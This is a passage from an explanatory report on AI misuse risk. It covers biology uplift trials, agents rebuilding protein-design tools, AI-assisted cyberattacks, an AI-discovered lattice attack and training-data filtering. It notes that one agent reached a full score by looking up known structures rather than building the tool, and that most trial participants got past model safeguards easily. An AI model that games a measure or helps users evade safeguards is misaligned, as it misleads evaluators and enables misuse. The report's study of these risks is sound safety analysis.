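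A model can also make false inferences. Huang, Zhu and Guo (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that sound inferences and fabrications come from the same mechanism, because a model learns to associate two things whether or not one causes the other. Suppose that everyone in the training text who lives in Lisbon speaks Portuguese and happens to play chess. A model given the name of a new resident may conclude that this person does both. Errors like this add up in a long procedure, as they do in long puzzle solutions. A user who can easily check each step will find them. That is often possible with software, but a laboratory experiment may take days to fail, and the user may still not know which step was wrong.

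### What general skill can and cannot fill in

Models now have enough general skill in programming and science to reconstruct some specialised work from a short description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild three AI tools that biologists use to design proteins and other molecules. The researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave the agents the original developers' training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, but no internet access.

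The table gives the average results for a tool that designs protein sequences, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure.

| Agent | Abstract only | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |

The full description of the method added only 5 to 9 points, so the agents could achieve most of their score without it. A score above 100% does not mean a better tool overall, because the agents optimised for this one measure. On a second tool, whose developers never released the code, all four agents came within 2% of the original with either text, though that measure was easy to score well on.

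No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by looking up known structures instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. Two of Claude Opus 5's six attempts reached about 60%, but their structures lacked a feature found in most natural proteins.

These results do not cleanly separate general skill from memory, because the code for the protein sequence tool has been public since 2022 and the researchers found moderate evidence that some agents remembered parts of the published tools. The distinction may not matter much to a developer who wants to restrict access to a tool. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that rebuilding tools this way could undermine access restrictions.

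However, the agents did not have to supply the data, and general skill cannot replace data that nobody has published. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes private data sets as an increasingly important source of ability in biological AI. For example, Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its drug design system to private data and methods.

Another gap in the training text is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by hand. A written protocol may say to wait until cells look healthy, but a beginner does not know what healthy cells look like. Published papers also contain mostly tidy results. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that OpenAI built because everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests based on published figures may miss.

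How much protection this gap offers is disputed. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying on the gap too heavily, since some misuse would require only basic skills. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments on DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

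### Measuring what a model adds

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

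The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

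Only four of the people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped more with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the success rate, to 2.62.

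The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence that there was no effect.

Models helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models as well, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies.

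Novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results. The models alone often did better still. On one molecular biology set, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, so some participants evidently failed to ask for the right help or rejected good answers.

This study also has weaknesses. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order, and a few found some of the questions online. The participants knew which condition they were in. The difference is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it.

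### The dispute over the laboratory trial

The laboratory result surprised many people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that a few months before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes predictions that 77 forecasters and specialists made in advance. According to Hong and colleagues, they expected 27% of participants to finish the core tasks with models and 12% without. They underestimated the difficulty of the work and overestimated how much the models would help.

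The obstacle may have been hand skills that text could not teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show what a written answer only describes. But when Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), they found another cause.

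Before they could assemble any DNA, participants had to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method for joining them. This part of the task needs no hand skill at all. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right components. Many had also requested wrong ones, however, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded in the end. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the handwork may have been a smaller obstacle than it seemed. (The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with good advice.)

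The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. They had surely read about every component and method involved, but they failed to combine them correctly for the particular case. So the third premise of the misuse argument was only partly true of models in mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models than the trial measured, though how much more is uncertain. One of the people who ran the trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and recommends running new ones every six months.

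### Is the same text a search away?

A common objection to filtering is that anyone can find the removed text with a search engine. The trials test this fairly, because the people without models could search the internet. In the laboratory they finished the core tasks about as often as the people with models, which supports the objection. On the computer tasks they did much worse, though much of the relevant information was presumably online for them too. Access to text evidently doesn't ensure that people can find the right page, understand it and apply it to a new case.

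One of the computer tasks separates these abilities a little, because Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave all its participants the main scientific paper on the subject. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, which is no real difference. Much of a model's benefit may therefore come from finding the right source. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

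If a person can find text that was filtered out of the training data by searching, so can a model with a search tool, and filtered models use supplied text well. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit what the search tool returns, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can give it any documents they like. Filtering is most useful for text that is hard to find, or that a novice would not know to look for.

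### Attacks that needed nothing new

The clearest evidence of actual misuse comes from cybersecurity. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined cheap open models, or access from illegal resellers, with software that directs AI agents. The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency added that the attackers exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave typical attackers only capabilities they could already get.

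Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had made the same point three weeks earlier. He expected more attacks "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and use long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A model can do this kind of harm without inventing a method, by recombining known ones, or perhaps just retrieving them, and trying them against thousands of systems.

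Filtering could in principle have reduced these attacks, since the models relied on knowledge that people had already written down, but it would be very difficult in practice. Descriptions of software weaknesses are widely available, and defenders need them to fix their systems. Even the software used in the attacks was originally for defence, and security teams use it to test their own networks. A model that is good at programming could also find many weaknesses by reading code, so removing this ability might require removing much of its programming ability as well.

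The agency's November description covers what attackers were doing, and the best models may be capable of much more. On December 1 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. That could still be a known kind of weakness in an unfamiliar place, so they may not have used a new method.

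### An attack that nobody had written down

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on November 30, are a different case. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here with hundreds of dimensions. Some new encryption systems rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in such a grid, which researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices with extra structure.

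The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential. A typical example is n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps. These figures illustrate the two kinds of growth and are not estimates for the attack itself. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the attack does not break the two main American lattice-based standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

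Filtering out existing attack instructions could not have prevented this result, because no instructions for this attack existed. The model did use what it had read, presumably including a great deal of algebra and earlier work on quantum algorithms. Removing that material would also remove much of the model's mathematical ability. This would hurt defenders too, since three of the four papers that Anthropic published support the security of some kinds of lattice system. As with the proofs in pure mathematics, it is unclear how much of the attack recombines known ideas and how much is new. The distinction hardly matters for choosing a safeguard, because the attack is built from ordinary mathematics either way.

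The developers therefore had to control who could see the results and which requests their models would carry out. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings on cryptography and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. These measures work only while the developer keeps control of the model, so they would not protect against an open-weight model with the same ability.

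### What developers do about training data

Most frontier developers already do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year. Most of these efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

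Safeguards applied after training may not hold. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants who had access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The models were from 2025, and newer safeguards may be better, but the result is an argument for removing at least some knowledge before training.

The AISI and SecureBio researchers suggest that developers of biological tools may need to be more careful about what they publish. Their results imply that the training data deserves particular attention, since the agents did nearly as well without the full paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, including on training data.

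Both filtering and secrecy hinder legitimate research. Filters delete harmless science along with dangerous text, and a model that has never read about a disease cannot help a doctor who treats it. Scientists who publish less make it harder for others to check and extend their work. NTI mentions the OpenFold consortium, which released all of the training data for its protein model, but regards it as an exception to the trend.

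Filtering material out of the training text does more harm when more people need it for good purposes. Few researchers need precise data on the most dangerous organisms, and a model cannot easily rebuild such data by reasoning, so removing it may give a lot of protection with little loss. Far more people need to know how software fails or how lattices behave, and a capable model could rebuild much of that knowledge even if it were filtered out. A developer can limit the loss for approved users by keeping the knowledge in a removable part of the network, or by supplying the missing documents when those users ask a question.
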